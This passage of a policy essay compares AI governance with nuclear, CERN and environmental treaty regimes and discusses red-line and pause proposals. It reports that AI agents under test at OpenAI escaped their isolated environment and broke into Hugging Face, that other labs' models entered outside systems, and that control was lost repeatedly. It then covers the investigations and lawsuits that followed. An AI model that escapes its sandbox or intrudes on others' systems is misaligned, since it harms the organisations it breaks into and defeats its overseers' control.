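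*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of proposals to govern AI on the nuclear model, collects several objections. AI develops faster than institutions respond, companies play a leading part in it, and states do not agree about the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Some researchers would therefore combine functions of the IAEA, the IPCC and other bodies instead of copying one of them. AI currently has no equivalent of the IAEA. Government institutes usually test models with the developer's permission, and the EU's AI Office can demand access but enforces only EU law.

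CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives scientists access to equipment that few countries could afford alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that people use "CERN for AI" to mean different projects. One would train the most advanced models safely and share the benefits, a second would apply AI to public needs such as medical research, and a third would study how to control AI systems. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposed the third.

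Governments have not built any of these on CERN's scale, although the EU has started a much smaller pilot that pools computing power and data for scientists. A joint laboratory would have to compete with companies for chips and specialists, whereas no company was trying to build a large particle collider.

All these proposals raise the question of whether one body should do everything. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) concluded from the history of other international regimes that getting locked into a badly designed central institution could be worse than having several uncoordinated ones. The London Protocol supports this warning, since its stalled amendment may also be delaying binding rules on newer methods.

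### Red lines and calls for a halt

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI, meaning uses or behaviours that every state would prohibit, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons or letting it copy itself without authorisation. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026. The journalist Maria Ressa, who announced the call at the UN, now co-chairs the UN panel, according to Xinhua.

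A month after that call, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement demanding a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Well over 100,000 people have signed the statement.

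Like decision X/33, the superintelligence statement would hold a technology back until the science was good enough and society had considered it properly. Neither document names anyone to judge when those conditions have been met. X/33 has more authority because governments adopted it by consensus, while the statement represents only those who signed it.

The statement's prohibition would be broader than X/33, which exempts small, controlled research. A ban on developing superintelligence would have to stop some research before anyone had built it. Regulators would need to know which training run might produce superintelligence, and even developers cannot predict that reliably. The CBD's members also acted in 2010, when nobody was ready to use stratospheric aerosols and no large industry stood to lose money. Specific red lines would be easier to adopt. Governments could list a few prohibited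 uses and add others by vote, as the London parties will be able to do with an annex once its rules are in force.

Industry leaders have joined the calls to slow down. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay arguing for a pause so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would bring the leading developers together to discuss the pace of development, but a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards.

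The executives have a reason to want a common rule, because a company that paused alone would lose customers to its competitors. Kate Adamala, by contrast, could give up her work on mirror cells because nobody was close to selling one. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no major developer is known to have stopped.

### Who responded to the Hugging Face break-in?

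In July 2026 OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human had directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The misbehaviour had begun in May. Anthropic and Google each also reported that models under test had entered the systems of three outside organisations.

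Independent researchers were among the first to investigate the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Two of the researchers work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was on contract from another research group. They published their findings on 26 August, about five weeks after the announcement. No treaty body for geoengineering or gene drives could have moved so quickly, but the investigators depended on OpenAI for access. METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents and would prefer independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

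American states also demanded information. A coalition of 15 asked OpenAI for more transparency in August (City & State PA, 2026), and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the company a "public nuisance" and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

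*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's argument that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI told officials it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident. OpenAI responds that California has singled it out for a problem every major developer has identified. It also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

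The EU was the only authority outside the United States with clear powers over OpenAI. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

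It is unclear how far the EU can regulate a model before it is on the market. The AI Act mainly regulates products already on the market, but a model can break into another company's systems before anyone sells it. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties run from the start of a large training run until the model's retirement, but Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, said there was no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply to a model still in testing. The Act's duty to report incidents is also of limited use if a company can fail to report one and the regulator finds out later. Soares reports that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

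The UN panel published its brief two months after OpenAI's announcement. It found that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which is a good argument for sharing reports internationally. But the panel described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity only as options, and no UN body has the authority to investigate a company.

Hugging Face is based in New York, so American officials had authority over both companies. If the agents had broken into a hospital in Kenya instead, Kenyan police could have opened a case but could not have searched OpenAI's offices without American help. Kenya might have invoked the no-harm rule and argued that the United States had regulated a dangerous activity too loosely. Its evidence would probably have been better than that of a country blaming a drought on aerosols. But courts have developed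 the rule mostly in cases of physical and environmental damage, and Kenya would have had the same trouble finding a court with jurisdiction.

Kenya might not even hear about the incident from the American government. The Cartagena Protocol at least requires a warning after some accidental releases. States adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents only five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, but they have no equivalent for AI.

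### Should AI copy the environmental treaties?

Supporters of the idea usually start with the Montreal Protocol. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes its success to clear scientific agreement on the danger, available substitutes for the harmful chemicals, and money and technology for developing countries. AI does not yet meet the first condition, because experts still disagree about the largest risks. It also does badly on the second, because a company cannot replace a highly capable model with a safer product that does the same job, as refrigerator makers could with their coolants. Governments could meet the third by offering poorer countries computing power or model access in return for accepting safety rules.

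The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Restricting trade in advanced chips could do the same for an AI agreement, if the few countries that make the chips and the equipment to produce them cooperated.

The parties to the London treaties have changed the annexes far more quickly than the articles. An AI treaty could therefore put its general duties in the main text and its technical limits in an annex that members could change by vote.

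Opponents of the analogy mostly point to speed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* concedes that AI moves faster than climate policy, involves more varied actors and has more immediate effects on competition. *Governing the unprecedented*, a forum post that looks for climate lessons, argues that even the best comparisons underestimate how quickly AI risks are arriving. It criticises a study for rating AI's economic stakes as "low to medium", a rating that is hard to defend.

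*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the United States should concentrate on domestic rules while international institutions are weak. Private standards bodies could work across borders more easily than governments, and working domestic rules would help the country use any later chance to reach an international agreement. This is realistic about present American policy, but people in other countries would have little influence over a private body that American companies had chosen. So far, the six companies in the White House Accord are also setting their own standards.

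The slow progress of the London amendment is a good reason not to wait for a comprehensive AI treaty. The objection that treaties are too slow applies strongly to any treaty with fixed technical limits, but only weakly to a duty to tell other governments about serious incidents, because that duty would not go out of date when the models changed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sees the governance problem moving from models to agents, and a notification rule could cover both.

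### What could environmental governance take from AI?

Scholars of geoengineering have begun to look at other technologies. DSG's *When Governance Lags* argues that treating solar geoengineering as unique can hide useful lessons. DSG's *Governance and Policy Resources* cautions that no analogy is perfect. It also says that binding law could prevent a country from acting alone but might take decades to build. Lawfare also doubts that governments could negotiate a new geoengineering treaty quickly enough to influence research, particularly without American leadership.

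Some practices from AI could be applied to geoengineering without a treaty. Outside researchers could examine a geoengineering company's records and equipment on its premises, as Wijk and colleagues did at OpenAI. Stardust could allow this without publishing its particle's composition if the researchers agreed to keep it confidential. Governments and funders could make this access a condition of contracts or grants, so that it would not depend on the company's goodwill.

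National laboratories could also test the same particle separately and compare results, as the AI institutes do with models. A disagreement would show governments where the science was still uncertain before anyone proposed a large release. If a company or a state launched something unexpected, a standing panel could publish a short assessment within weeks. The UN's AI panel took two months to assess the Hugging Face incident, whereas the ozone treaties' scientific panel normally reports every four years.

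Governments could also restrict geoengineering by controlling the equipment it needs, as they do with chips for AI. Sulfur is far too common to restrict, but a large aerosol programme would need special aircraft that few companies could build. Governments could agree to export such aircraft only to countries that had published an impact assessment and consulted their neighbours. This might restrain a medium-sized country acting alone, but not the United States or China, which could build their own aircraft.
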